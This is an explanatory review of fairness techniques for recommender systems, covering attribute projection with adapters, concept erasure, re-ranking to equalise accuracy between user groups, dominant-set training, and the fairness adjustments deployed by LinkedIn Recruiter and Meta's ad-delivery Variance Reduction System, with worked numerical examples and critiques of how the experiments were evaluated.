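A single attribute must have a weight of 1, so its projection is applied at full strength, but with three equally weighted attributes, each projection is applied at one third of its strength. Even if $P_k$ would delete a direction completely at full strength, two thirds of it then remains unless another projection also acts on it. Cui and colleagues say that attributes that leak more get larger weights. But they train the gate only to improve recommendations, so its training doesn't reward removing the attributes that leak most.

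For the repair, each attribute has an "expert", a small correction to the layer's fixed weight matrix $O$:

$$y = O h^* + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \beta_k\, U_k V_k\, h^*.$$

$U_k$ and $V_k$ are thin matrices, which keeps the number of trainable parameters low. For vectors of 1,000 numbers, an expert of the size used here has 16,000 parameters, compared with a million for a full matrix. A second gate sets each $\beta_k$ between 0 and 1. The experts receive only $h^*$, so they cannot restore information that the projections have deleted, but they can amplify a signal that the projections have only shrunk.

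### The comparison with UP5

Cui and colleagues compare their method with UP5 on MovieLens 1M and on customer data from an African insurer. Their measure, the leakage gap, is the average distance of an attacker's AUC from 0.5 in percentage points, so an AUC of 0.60 is a gap of 10. In direct recommendation on MovieLens, with gender, age and occupation all hidden, the mean gap was 3.21 for UP5 and 0.78 for their method. Hit@1 was 20.2 per cent for UP5 and 43.2 per cent for their method.

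Including each system's own base model changes how the systems compare. The table's insurance rows cover marital status, age and occupation. Each base model's mean gap is the average of the published figures for the separate attributes.

| Task | System | Hit@1, base → corrected | Mean leakage gap, base → corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, direct | UP5 | 20.6% → 20.2% | 16.2 → 3.21 |
| MovieLens, direct | Projection and adapters | 45.2% → 43.2% | 19.7 → 0.78 |
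| MovieLens, sequential | Projection and adapters | 58.0% → 56.1% | 17.8 → 0.17 |
| Insurance, direct | UP5 | 82.5% → 81.6% | 7.5 → 0.74 |
| Insurance, direct | Projection and adapters | 57.7% → 57.4% | 5.5 → 0.13 |

The new method had a large lead on MovieLens before any correction, because its base model was more than twice as accurate as P5. On the insurance data, P5 is the better base model for first choices, and UP5 leads by 24 points. Each method is slightly less accurate than its own base model in every row.

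The leakage figures are not strictly comparable either. Cui and colleagues took UP5's results from the original paper, where the attacker was a seven-layer network, but their own attacker had only two layers. They also used leakage during training to decide whether to recalculate the projection, which gave their method an advantage against that kind of attacker. The difference between 3.21 and 0.78 therefore does not establish that UP5 would leak more under identical conditions, though it might.

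### Why removing more costs less

Accuracy was higher when gender, age and occupation were all hidden than when only one was. In sequential recommendation, hiding gender alone lowered Hit@1 from 58.0 to 39.7 per cent, and hiding age or occupation alone lowered it by a similar amount. With all three hidden, it was 56.1 per cent. Direct recommendation on MovieLens shows the same pattern, with 34.6 to 37.1 per cent for single attributes and 43.2 per cent for all three.

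The design of the adapter might explain this, but removing information cannot. With three attributes, the projections share a total weight of 1, so each can be much milder than when used alone. The joint version also has three experts to repair the damage instead of one. Milder projections would normally leave more information about each attribute, yet measured leakage in the sequential task was lowest for the joint version. Either later training made the attributes harder to detect, or the two-layer attacker failed to detect information that was still there.

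Cui and colleagues did not test the projection and the adapters separately, so their results cannot show which preserves accuracy. Separating their effects would require training one version with only the adapters and another with only the projection, for the same length of time. If the adapters alone raised Hit@1 well above 58 per cent, the projection would be reducing accuracy more than it appears to in the table.

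Hiding occupation in the sequential task raised UP5's Hit@1 from 30.3 to 31.7 per cent, though extra training may explain the gain. Hua and colleagues train the prompts partly on the recommendation loss, so the prompts can improve recommendations whether or not they hide anything.

### What the usual tests miss

Neither Hua and colleagues nor Cui and colleagues report accuracy by gender, so the utility gaps of their methods are unknown. Ma and colleagues sort the tests for language-model recommenders into four kinds, each of which can miss a problem that another would detect.

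| Kind of test | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive attribute | Whether lists change with the stated attribute, or whether vectors reveal it | Whether a change harms anyone |
| Preference-aligned | Whether groups benefit equally from their recommendations | Harms outside the chosen measure of benefit, or errors in estimating what people want |
| Target-specific | Whether groups get equal outcomes in one field, such as jobs or university places | Problems in other fields, or real differences in qualifications |
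| Item-side | Whether items and their providers get a fair share of attention | Poor recommendations for a group of users |

Random variation can also look like bias in tests that change the prompt, because a language model usually picks words partly at random and may answer the same prompt differently each time. If two runs with "male" share 80 per cent of their films, an overlap of 79 per cent between "male" and "female" is no evidence of bias. Ma and colleagues found that many studies report only a single run. Results also depend on the wording of the prompt and the choice of candidate items, and most of the evidence comes from prompts in English.

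Nearly all these tests examine one list of recommendations at a time. In a conversation, the user's reaction to one recommendation becomes part of the prompt for the next, so a small difference between groups could grow. According to Ma and colleagues, little research has examined whether fairness gains last over many turns.

### Erasing an attribute once for many tasks

A company might want to remove gender from its users' embeddings once and then use them for films, news and jobs alike. *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, the November 2026 paper by He and colleagues on erasing concepts from image embeddings, gives reasons to doubt that one correction can suit every task. The cost depends on how strongly the attribute is associated with what each task predicts. They measure this by

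$$\beta = P(W=1 \mid Z=1) - P(W=1 \mid Z=0),$$

where $W$ is the outcome and $Z$ the attribute.

Suppose that computing students are 50 percentage points more common among men than among women, so that $\beta$ is 0.5. Suppose also that, within each gender, a linear score ranks a random computing student above a random other student 80 per cent of the time. Standard linear erasure makes the average score equal for men and women. Since more of the men study computing, this pushes men's scores down relative to those of women with the same subject. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, and erasure leaves the rankings within each gender alone, the formula by He and colleagues gives

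$$\Phi\big((1-\beta)\,\Phi^{-1}(0.8)\big) = 0.66,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A male computing student now outranks a woman who studies something else only 66 per cent of the time. In the reverse comparison, between a female computing student and a man who studies something else, the figure rises to 90 per cent. But strong association makes the first kind of pair much more common, so overall accuracy falls. With $\beta$ at zero, neither figure would move.

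He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for it. Here $\beta$ was 0.77. Erasing the attribute lowered a linear classifier's AUC for the diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731. Among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker could still detect the tube with an AUC of 0.771, down from 0.870. Removing only the differences that remain within each diagnosis gave an AUC of 0.865 for the diagnosis, while the attacker's AUC was almost the same, at 0.767.

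Tests on photographs of faces covered 85 pairs of task and attribute. Erasure hurt performance on the task mainly where the two were strongly associated, and the formula predicted most of this loss using the original embeddings. A company could therefore estimate the loss for each task before erasing anything. The formula works for linear classifiers but greatly overestimates the loss for neural networks, which can recover much of the hidden information about the task. In the face tests, neural networks could also recover most of the erased information about the attribute.

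None of these experiments involved recommenders, so applying the results to them takes some care. Erasing the attribute within each outcome requires enough people labelled with every combination of outcome and attribute to learn from. Even in the X-ray data, few patients had a tube but no collapsed lung. A recommender with thousands of films or vacancies has thousands of outcomes, most of them rare. It would probably have to group them, for instance by genre or occupation, and use a different correction for each service.

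## Re-ranking lists to equalise accuracy between user groups

A company that cannot retrain its recommender can still change the lists it produces. In *User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) take more candidates from the base model than the user will see, then choose the final items from them so that two groups of users get similar accuracy.

Their two groups are active and inactive Amazon customers rather than women and men. Vassøy and Langseth exclude studies of such groups from their survey because they see such work as part of older research on users with little data. But the calculation works for any two groups, and Boratto and colleagues later applied it to gender and age.

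### The optimisation

Let $w_{ui}$ be 1 if user $u$'s final list includes item $i$, and 0 otherwise. With $N$ candidates per user and $k$ places on the final list, the method solves

$$\max_{w} \sum_u \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_{ui}\,\hat{y}_{ui} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \left|\,\overline{M}_A - \overline{M}_B\,\right| \le \varepsilon, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_{ui} = k, \quad w_{ui} \in \{0,1\}.$$

Here $\hat{y}_{ui}$ is the base model's score, $\overline{M}_A$ and $\overline{M}_B$ are the average accuracies of the two groups, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest gap allowed between them. Without this limit, each user would get their $k$ highest-scoring items.

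Li and colleagues measure accuracy by F1, which combines the share of recommended items that are relevant with the share of relevant items that the list contains. For a user with $m_u$ relevant items it is

$$F1_u = \frac{2\sum_i w_{ui}\,r_{ui}}{k+m_u},$$

where $r_{ui}$ is 1 if item $i$ is relevant to the user. F1 is a weighted sum of the choices $w_{ui}$, so standard integer-programming software can handle the limit. The problem is too large to solve exactly, and the team settled for good solutions that may not be the best. The chosen items then appear in the order of their original scores.

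The limit applies to group averages, so the best list for one user depends on everyone else's. A service would have to calculate all lists together instead of one at a time as people log in.

### An instance with two customers

Suppose a grocery site has one active customer, Eva, and one inactive customer, Finn. The base model proposes three products for each, and the site shows two. For simplicity, accuracy here is the share of the two products shown that the customer later buys.

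| Product | Eva: score, will buy | Finn: score, will buy |
|---|---|---|
| Tea | 0.90, yes | 0.80, no |
| Rice | 0.80, yes | 0.60, no |
| Jam | 0.75, no | 0.50, yes |

The base model shows both of them tea and rice. The only change worth considering for either is to swap rice for jam, because swapping tea for jam would give the same accuracy but a lower score.

| Eva sees | Finn sees | Total score | Accuracy for Eva and Finn | Gap |
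|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea, rice | Tea, rice | 3.10 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| Tea, rice | Tea, jam | 3.00 | 1 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tea, jam | Tea, rice | 3.05 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 |
| Tea, jam | Tea, jam | 2.95 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |

With a limit of 0.5, the method picks the third row, which has the highest total score of the rows that meet the limit. Eva loses a product she wanted and Finn gains nothing. The second row also meets the limit and would have helped Finn. With any limit below 0.5, only the last row qualifies.

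Unequal group sizes make this kind of levelling down more likely. If there are 19 inactive customers for every active one, removing one correct item from each active customer's list narrows the gap about as much as adding one to the list of each of the 19 inactive customers.

### Results on Amazon data

Li and colleagues used Amazon reviews of beauty, grocery and health products, with between 14,681 and 38,609 users per data set. They hid a tenth of the interactions for testing, and the model ranked each user's hidden items against 100 random products the user had never bought. The most active 5 per cent of users formed one group and everyone else formed the other. The table shows NDCG@10 for neural collaborative filtering before and after re-ranking.

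| Data set | All users | Active | Inactive | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 0.351 → 0.363 | 0.618 → 0.409 | 0.327 → 0.359 | 0.291 → 0.050 |
| Grocery | 0.389 → 0.401 | 0.683 → 0.500 | 0.361 → 0.392 | 0.322 → 0.109 |
| Health | 0.336 → 0.343 | 0.617 → 0.426 | 0.309 → 0.335 | 0.308 → 0.090 |

The gaps shrank by two thirds or more, and recommendations for inactive users improved. But 86 to 88 per cent of the narrowing came from worse recommendations for active users. The overall average still rose because there were many more inactive users.

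The team also grouped users by total spending and by the most expensive product they had bought. Across all three groupings, three data sets and four base models, overall accuracy never fell.

Part of the gap in F1 comes from how F1 is calculated. On a list of ten, a user with one hidden purchase can score at most 0.18, while a user with four can reach 0.57. Even perfect recommendations for both groups would leave a gap, and the method can close it only by removing correct items from active users' lists.

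### Labels for purchases that have not happened yet

To calculate the gap, the method needs the label $r_{ui}$, which indicates whether a user will want an item they have not yet bought. Li and colleagues do not state where they got these labels. *Experiments on Generalizability of User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Rahmani, Naghiaei and colleagues, 2022) lists the method among those that assume access to the true labels.

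The published results suggest the same. With users grouped by their most expensive purchase, the F1 gap on the test data was exactly 1, 2, 4 or 5 percentage points in six of twelve cases. Such exact values would be unlikely unless the team had set the limit at those values and calculated it from the test purchases.

If so, the re-ranker had data on which candidates each user later bought. It could move those items onto inactive users' lists, which would explain why overall accuracy never fell. A live service does not have this information, so the experiments do not show that it would get the same improvement.

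A service could instead use the base model's estimates of relevance, but the limit would then apply to the estimated gap. Suppose the model's estimates imply that 3.0 of every ten recommendations are relevant for active users and 2.8 for inactive ones, and the limit is 0.5. The estimated gap is only 0.2, so the re-ranker changes nothing, even if the true figure for inactive users is 1.2. Before using the estimates, the service would have to check on past data that they are equally reliable for both groups.

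Rahmani and colleagues re-ran the method with estimated labels on eight data sets and six base models. They grouped users in two ways, separating either the most active 5 per cent or the 20 per cent with the most popular items in their histories. On average the gap fell by 42 per cent and NDCG rose by 4 per cent. The table shows NDCG@10 for some of their tests on Epinions, a product-review site, and on Last.fm.

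| Data set and base model | Favoured group | All users | Favoured group's score | Other users' score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epinions, neural collaborative filtering | Most active | 0.0451 → 0.0488 | 0.0865 → 0.0548 | 0.0429 → 0.0485 | 0.0436 → 0.0062 |
| Epinions, neural collaborative filtering | Most popular items | 0.0451 → 0.0457 | 0.0663 → 0.0629 | 0.0398 → 0.0414 | 0.0265 → 0.0215 |
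| Last.fm, variational autoencoder | Most active | 0.0560, unchanged | 0.0651, unchanged | 0.0556, unchanged | 0.0095, unchanged |
| Last.fm, variational autoencoder | Most popular items | 0.0560 → 0.0536 | 0.0808 → 0.0544 | 0.0498 → 0.0534 | 0.0309 → 0.0010 |

The effect depends heavily on the choice of user groups. In the third row, the re-ranker left a real gap unchanged, perhaps because the estimated gap was already within the limit. In the last row, it closed the gap almost completely, but overall accuracy fell.

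The gains for inactive users on Epinions are hard to explain, because the estimated labels give the re-ranker no new information about users' preferences. Rahmani and colleagues point out that inactive users are the majority. This explains why the overall average rose with their scores, but not why their scores rose.

### Shifting predicted ratings by group

Ashokan and Haas (2021) avoid the problem of unseen labels by measuring a difference between groups in the training data and adding it to new predictions. Vassøy and Langseth describe two versions, both for star ratings. One corrects each group's average error on each item, and the other adds the average difference between the two groups' predicted ratings to one group's predictions.

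Suppose that Ana is choosing between two films, and that the training data gives these averages:

| Film | Women: predicted, actual | Men: predicted | Ana's prediction | After correcting the error | After matching the men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heist | 3.8, 3.6 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Letters | 3.4, 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

The model underestimated women's ratings of Letters by 0.5 stars and overestimated their ratings of Heist by 0.2. Correcting these errors, which aims at equal accuracy, moves Letters to the top of Ana's list. Adjusting women's predicted ratings to match men's, which aims at recommendation independence, adds 0.2 to Letters and 0.3 to Heist, so Heist stays ahead. This adjustment ignores how women actually rated the films.

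Either version needs only one addition per prediction, and the service can calculate each user's list separately. But every woman gets the same shift, whatever her own taste. If only one woman has rated a film, her rating alone sets the correction for all other women. If a deep model has memorised its training data, the correction will be close to zero, as would a penalty on training losses.

### Pulling inactive users towards similar active ones

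*In-processing User Constrained Dominant Sets for User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2023) argues that correcting unfairness only after training is too late, because active users have more influence on training and re-ranking does not improve the poorly trained embeddings of inactive users. It instead changes the training so that each inactive user's embedding also learns from a few similar active users.

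To find them, the method counts how many items each pair of users has in common and puts the counts in a matrix $H$, which covers one inactive user and all the active ones. It then gives every user a weight $x_i$ by solving

$$\max_x \; x^\top (H - \alpha D)\,x, \qquad x_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i x_i = 1,$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active user and a 0 for the inactive one. The constant $\alpha$ is larger than the largest eigenvalue of the active users' part of $H$. Any solution made up only of active users therefore has a negative value, while putting all the weight on the inactive user gives 0, so the best solution must include the inactive user. The users with positive weights form what mathematicians call a constrained dominant set.

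Suppose an inactive user shares four items with each of three active users. Two of the active users also share six items with each other, but neither shares any with the third. With $\alpha = 7$, the inactive user gets a weight of 0.53, those two get 0.22 each, and the third gets 0.03. A simple count of items shared with the inactive user would weight all three active users equally. The method favours groups whose members resemble one another, so it is less likely to match people just because they bought the same few popular products.

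Training then adds a penalty to the usual loss:

$$L_{total} = L + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{u \in T} \left\|\, p_u - \bar{p}_{C(u)} \,\right\|^2.$$

$T$ is the set of inactive users, and $\bar{p}_{C(u)}$ is the average embedding of the three active users with the highest weights for user $u$. Averaging many more than three made the results worse, because the average then no longer reflects what is distinctive about the inactive user.

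The paper also criticises the way Li's team tested re-ranking. An active user with five hidden purchases among 100 random products has an easier test than an inactive user with one, which exaggerates the accuracy gap between the groups. The 2023 experiments therefore used one hidden item per user, ranked against 99 others. The table gives NDCG@10 for inactive users, then active users, with neural collaborative filtering as the base model. Gowalla is a data set of visits to places.

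| Data set | Base model | Re-ranking | Dominant sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epinions | 0.360, 0.380 | 0.360, 0.373 | 0.401, 0.409 |
| MovieLens | 0.441, 0.535 | 0.441, 0.507 | 0.503, 0.539 |
| Gowalla | 0.390, 0.472 | 0.390, 0.461 | 0.397, 0.429 |

Re-ranking narrowed the gap only by making recommendations worse for active users. Like re-ranking, the DRO method by Wen's team changed little for inactive users. The dominant-sets method improved recommendations for inactive users on all three data sets, although active users on Gowalla lost more than they did under re-ranking.

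In all twelve comparisons, covering four base models and three data sets, the dominant-sets method had a higher overall NDCG and a smaller NDCG gap between user groups than re-ranking. Re-ranking had a smaller gap in F1, the gap it is designed to limit, in three of the twelve. These results come from the paper that introduced the dominant-sets method, which used the re-ranker's default settings, and tuning might have improved the re-ranker's results.

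The new method takes longer to train than the others compared, and the paper did not test it on demographic groups. If the groups were defined by gender, it would pull women's embeddings towards those of men with overlapping histories. This assumes that such men are a good guide to what the women would like. Chen and colleagues made a similar assumption when they borrowed preferences across groups.

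### What the candidate list leaves out

A re-ranker can recommend only what is on the candidate list. Suppose an inactive customer will buy five new products, which the base model ranks 8th, 35th, 70th, 400th and 900th. A list of the top 20 candidates contains one of them, a list of 50 contains two and a list of 100 contains three. Even a perfectly accurate re-ranker could not recommend the other two from the list of 100.

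This limit matters most for the group the base model serves worst, because the items its members want tend to rank lowest. If those items are missing, the re-ranker can narrow the gap only by making the other group's lists worse. Li's tests avoided much of this difficulty because they ranked each user's hidden purchases against only 100 other products instead of the full catalogue, which has 8,713 products for groceries.

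Longer candidate lists take more computation. For the 14,681 grocery customers, going from 20 to 100 candidate items per customer raises the number of yes-or-no choices from about 294,000 to nearly 1.5 million. Longer lists also include items with lower scores, which can reduce accuracy. The same trade-off applies to re-rankers designed for fairness to the people being recommended, such as job candidates.

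In *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation*, Mansoury, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how the number of candidates affects re-rankers that spread recommendations over more of the catalogue. The re-rankers produced final lists of ten from 20, 50 or 100 candidates. Longer candidate lists gave items more equal exposure but made recommendations less accurate. On MovieLens, one re-ranker took 3.7 times as long with 100 candidates as with 20.

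### Transforming the ratings first

Mansoury and colleagues found that changing the training data can reduce the need for long lists. In their data, popular items also receive most of the high ratings, so a model trained on star ratings favours them even more. They call this combination multifactorial bias. To reduce it, they replace each rating by its percentile among all the ratings of the same item:

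$$\text{percentile} = \frac{100 \times \text{position in ascending order}}{\text{number of ratings} + 1}.$$

Tied ratings all take the position of the last of them. If a film has the ratings 4, 5, 5 and 5, the 4 becomes 20 and each 5 becomes 80. If another film has the ratings 1, 2, 3 and 4, its 4 becomes 80. Popular films then no longer have higher values on average than obscure ones.

Re-ranking 20 candidates from a matrix factorization model trained on these percentiles often gave better results than re-ranking 100 candidates from a model trained on the original ratings. For one re-ranker on MovieLens, the share of the catalogue recommended to at least one user rose from 25 to 34 per cent, and NDCG rose from 0.068 to 0.11. For another, tested on four data sets, running time fell by 72 to 78 per cent, NDCG rose on all four, and exposure became more equal on three. Part of the accuracy gain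 comes from the shorter list, since shorter lists were also more accurate with the original ratings.

These results concern the exposure of items, not accuracy for demographic groups such as women and men. Mansoury and colleagues leave fairness to users for future work. The transformation also needs enough star ratings per item, so a service that records only clicks cannot use it. A similar method for narrowing a gap between user groups would first have to make the base model give higher ranks to items that the worse-served group wants. The links that Boratto's team added to the interaction graph might do this, and a re-ranker could then find those items on a shorter candidate list.

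## Fairness adjustments in deployed products: LinkedIn and Meta

Almost all the results so far come from tests on past data, but LinkedIn and Meta have made fairness adjustments to live products, both by post-processing. LinkedIn re-ranks the job candidates that recruiters see, and Meta changes who sees adverts for housing, jobs and credit. Re-ranking for equal accuracy requires knowing what each user will want. The two companies avoid this requirement by adjusting only each group's share of places on a list, for LinkedIn, or views of an advert, for Meta.

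### Target proportions for job candidates

LinkedIn Recruiter is a search tool for employers. A recruiter enters criteria such as a job title and a city, the system retrieves the members who match, and a model ranks them by the likelihood of a successful hire. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes a final step that reorders the candidates so that women and men appear in chosen proportions. This step adjusts for groups of item providers (the candidates) rather than users (the recruiters). Moving a woman up the ranking always moves someone else down.

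The target for group $a$, written $p_a$, is its share of all the members who match the search. If women are 40 per cent of the matches, they should hold about 40 per cent of the places, however far down the list the recruiter reads. With $c_a(k)$ for the number of candidates from group $a$ in the first $k$ places, the condition is

$$\lfloor k\,p_a \rfloor \;\le\; c_a(k) \;\le\; \lceil k\,p_a \rceil \quad \text{for every } k,$$

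where the brackets on the left round down and those on the right round up.

Geyik and colleagues count everyone who matches the search as qualified, so by their definition the target gives qualified women and men the same chance of a place near the top. But if the recruiter's criteria are unfair, the target will be too. For example, when a recruiter asks for ten years in a senior post and few women have held one, few women will match, and their target will be low. Re-ranking can't correct this because it only reorders the candidates who match.

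### Filling ten places

LinkedIn uses a greedy rule that fills the list from the top and never revises an earlier choice. At each position, the rule checks whether any groups are about to fall below their minimums. If so, it takes the highest-scoring remaining candidate from those groups. Otherwise, it takes the highest-scoring remaining candidate from the groups that have not reached their maximums.

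Suppose women are 40 per cent of the matches. The top eight men score 0.95, 0.93, 0.91, 0.89, 0.87, 0.85, 0.83 and 0.81, and the top four women score 0.88, 0.84, 0.80 and 0.76.

| Place | Minimum number of women so far | Choice | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Man | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0 | Man | 0.93 |
| 3 | 1 | Woman | 0.88 |
| 4 | 1 | Man | 0.91 |
| 5 | 2 | Woman | 0.84 |
| 6 | 2 | Man | 0.89 |
| 7 | 2 | Man | 0.87 |
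| 8 | 3 | Woman | 0.80 |
| 9 | 3 | Man | 0.85 |
| 10 | 4 | Woman | 0.76 |

By score alone, the top ten would be eight men and two women, with the women in fifth and eighth place. Under the rule, two women with scores of 0.80 and 0.76 replace two men with scores of 0.83 and 0.81, and the average score drops from 0.876 to 0.868. The table leaves out the maximum because, with two groups, one exceeds its maximum exactly when the other falls below its minimum.

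Geyik and colleagues prove that the greedy rule always meets the minimums when there are three groups or fewer and each has enough candidates. With four or more groups, such as combinations of gender and age, several groups can need the same position to reach their minimums, and the rule can give it to only one of them. Geyik and colleagues also describe a more complex rule that rearranges earlier choices and always meets the minimums. LinkedIn chose the greedy rule because it was simple to build and kept the highest scores in simulations.

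### A three-week live test

In 2018 LinkedIn tested the re-ranking for three weeks on hundreds of thousands of Recruiter users. A random half got re-ranked lists, and the others got lists ordered by the model's scores.

| Measure | Ordinary ranking | Re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with representative results | 33% | 95% |
| Average skew against the less well represented gender, top 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |
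| Messages that recruiters sent | – | Within 1% of ordinary ranking |
| Messages that candidates answered positively | – | Within 1% of ordinary ranking |

A search counts as representative only if both genders reach their minimum at every place on the list. This standard is strict, so although only 33 per cent of the original lists met it, the rest were not necessarily badly skewed. The skew is the logarithm of the ratio of a group's actual share to its target share. The definition uses natural logarithms, so the starting skew of −0.259 corresponds to about 77 per cent of the target share, and −0.011 to 99 per cent. A numerical example in the paper uses base ten instead, which would make the starting share lower, at about 55 per cent of the target.

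Neither change in messages was statistically significant, and LinkedIn extended the re-ranking to all Recruiter users worldwide. The published results show no visible harm to the business from fairer lists. They give only the total number of messages, so they do not show whether recruiters contacted or hired more women.

The LinkedIn team corrected the ranking rather than the model mostly for practical reasons. LinkedIn applies business rules after the model scores the candidates, for instance to remove people who already work at the recruiter's company, and these rules could undo an earlier correction. Engineers can also add a final step without rebuilding the rest of the system. In the team's experience, this was easier than removing bias from the data or during training, partly because many features carry the same demographic information and both the features and the models keep changing.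 Geyik and colleagues add that adoption depended on agreement between the product, legal, public relations and engineering teams. A simple target helped, because a recruiter can see the gender balance of a talent pool and find the same balance in the results.

### Who could see an advert and who does

Meta's adjustment concerns users again. An advertiser on Facebook or Instagram chooses an audience, but Meta's system decides which members of that audience see the advert. Each time someone is about to see one, the eligible adverts compete in an auction on

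$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{quality}.$$

The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that a user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on a link. If a model predicts that women rarely click on adverts for lorry-driving jobs, those adverts will win fewer auctions to be shown to women, even if the employer targeted everyone.

In June 2022 the US Department of Justice sued Meta, alleging that its housing adverts discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics in breach of the Fair Housing Act. The two sides settled within days. According to the Justice Department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid the maximum civil penalty of $115,054 and agreed to develop the Variance Reduction System (VRS). Austin (2023) reports in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* that Meta launched the VRS for US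 housing adverts in January 2023 and had extended it to US job and credit adverts by October. The settlement did not require that extension.

The VRS compares two shares. The delivery ratio $D_g$ is the share of an advert's impressions, or views, that went to group $g$. The eligible ratio $E_g$ is the group's share of all the advert impressions that the chosen audience received on Meta in the previous 30 days. The "variance" is half the sum of the absolute differences,

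$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_g \left|\,E_g - D_g\,\right|,$$

and has nothing to do with variance in the statistical sense. It is the smallest fraction of impressions that would have to move between groups for the two ratios to match.

Suppose an audience contains 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and in the last month each woman saw 30 adverts and each man saw 20. Women's eligible ratio is 60 per cent, not 50, because people who see more adverts count for more. If 30 per cent of a job advert's impressions go to women, the variance is 0.6 minus 0.3, or 0.3.

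This is a form of recommendation independence within the audience that the advertiser chose. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* that it can also be called equal opportunity, if belonging to the audience counts as being qualified. Under either name, a correct prediction that women will click less often does not justify showing them fewer job adverts. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) explains the concern with the example of physics careers, in which women may express less interest because they have had fewer role models.

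### Changing the bids

During an advert's first batch of impressions, the VRS only counts viewers by gender and estimated race. It then adds random noise to the totals so that nobody can infer an individual's group from them, and works out which groups are below their eligible ratio. From then on, whenever the advert enters an auction, a controller decides whether to raise its bid for that viewer. The system counts again after every further batch.

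Suppose the advert has a bid of $5, an estimated action rate of 0.04 and a quality score of 0.05, while its strongest rival has a total value of 0.28. The advert's total is 5 × 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.25, so it loses. Multiplying the bid by 1.2 raises the total to 0.29, so the advert wins.

The controller learns when to do this by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. Meta trains it in advance on recorded and simulated auctions. The reward, calculated at the end of each batch, is the number of impressions that went to groups below target at the last count minus the number that went to groups above target. If women were below target and received 60 of the next 100 impressions, the reward is 60 − 40 = 20. The reward would be highest if all 100 went to women, so frequent recounts are needed to keep the correction from overshooting. Meta trains separate controllers for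 gender and race and combines them by a fixed rule, because an impression that narrows one gap can widen the other.

The controller receives the direction of each gap and an embedding that summarises the viewer's past behaviour, but not the viewer's gender or race. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) argues that leaving these out makes little difference, because the system slows delivery to men and speeds it up to women, which has the same effect as using gender directly. The VRS depends on the demographic traces that methods for neutral representation try to remove. If the embedding revealed nothing about gender, the controller would have no way to choose auctions that reach more women.

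### Estimating race without asking

Facebook users state their gender themselves, and the VRS leaves out impressions from people whose gender is unknown. For race, Meta uses Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which the RAND Corporation developed for data sets that lack this information. It combines US census figures on surnames with figures on where people live:

$$P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname, ZIP code}) \;\propto\; P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname}) \times P(\text{ZIP code} \mid \text{race}).$$

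Suppose that 70 per cent of people with a certain surname are white and 30 per cent are Black, and that one in 10,000 of the country's white residents and five in 10,000 of its Black residents live in a certain ZIP code. Multiplying the surname and ZIP code figures for each group gives relative weights of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for white and 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 for Black. The probability that someone with this surname and ZIP code is Black is therefore 1.5/(0.7 + 1.5), or 68 per cent. Meta runs this calculation on batches of viewers, adds the noisy results to the advert's totals and then clears the batch.

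Assigning individuals to the wrong group can make an advert's delivery look more balanced than it is. Suppose an audience is half Black and half white, and the method assigns 20 per cent of each group to the other. If 65 per cent of an advert's impressions go to Black users, the measured share is 0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 59 per cent. The measured variance is therefore 9 per cent, when the true variance is 15 per cent. Such errors also weaken the signal that the controller needs to correct the imbalance.

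The noise that Meta adds for privacy mainly affects adverts with few impressions. Independent errors partly cancel, so their total grows more slowly than the count. For example, if each batch of 100 impressions adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 to a group's count, the total noise after four batches has a standard deviation of 10, or 2.5 per cent of the 400 impressions. After 100 batches it is 50, or 0.5 per cent of the 10,000 impressions.

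### The compliance targets

In January 2023, Meta and the Justice Department agreed on how many housing adverts had to stay below a given variance in each four-month reporting period. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, list the targets:

| Largest variance | Impressions per advert | Target for gender | Target for estimated race |
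|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 or more | 90.2% | 80.1% |
| 10% | 1,000 or more | 91.7% | 81.0% |
| 5% | 300 or more | 78.3% | 56.8% |
| 5% | 1,000 or more | 84.5% | 61.0% |

The first figure means that at least 90.2 per cent of housing adverts with 300 or more impressions must have a gender variance of 10 per cent or less. The targets for race are lower, so nearly a fifth of adverts may exceed even the looser limit for racial variance.

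Timmaraju and colleagues, who work at Meta, report that the VRS significantly improved this measure in live tests. Guidehouse, a firm that Meta proposed and paid with the Justice Department's consent, checked compliance and had issued five reports by October 2024. Austin says the first two found that Meta had met the targets. Guidehouse recalculated the variances from totals that Meta supplied. It had no data on individual impressions, so it created an artificial data set to test the method. It could therefore confirm that Meta's arithmetic was correct, but had little means of checking the totals.

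### What happened to real adverts

Imana and colleagues tested the system as ordinary advertisers. They ran the same advert twice, once labelled as a housing advert, which switches the VRS on, and once without the label. Advertisers must label real housing adverts, so the team used six other kinds, including adverts for a hair product, golf, university courses and insurance. Each ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20.

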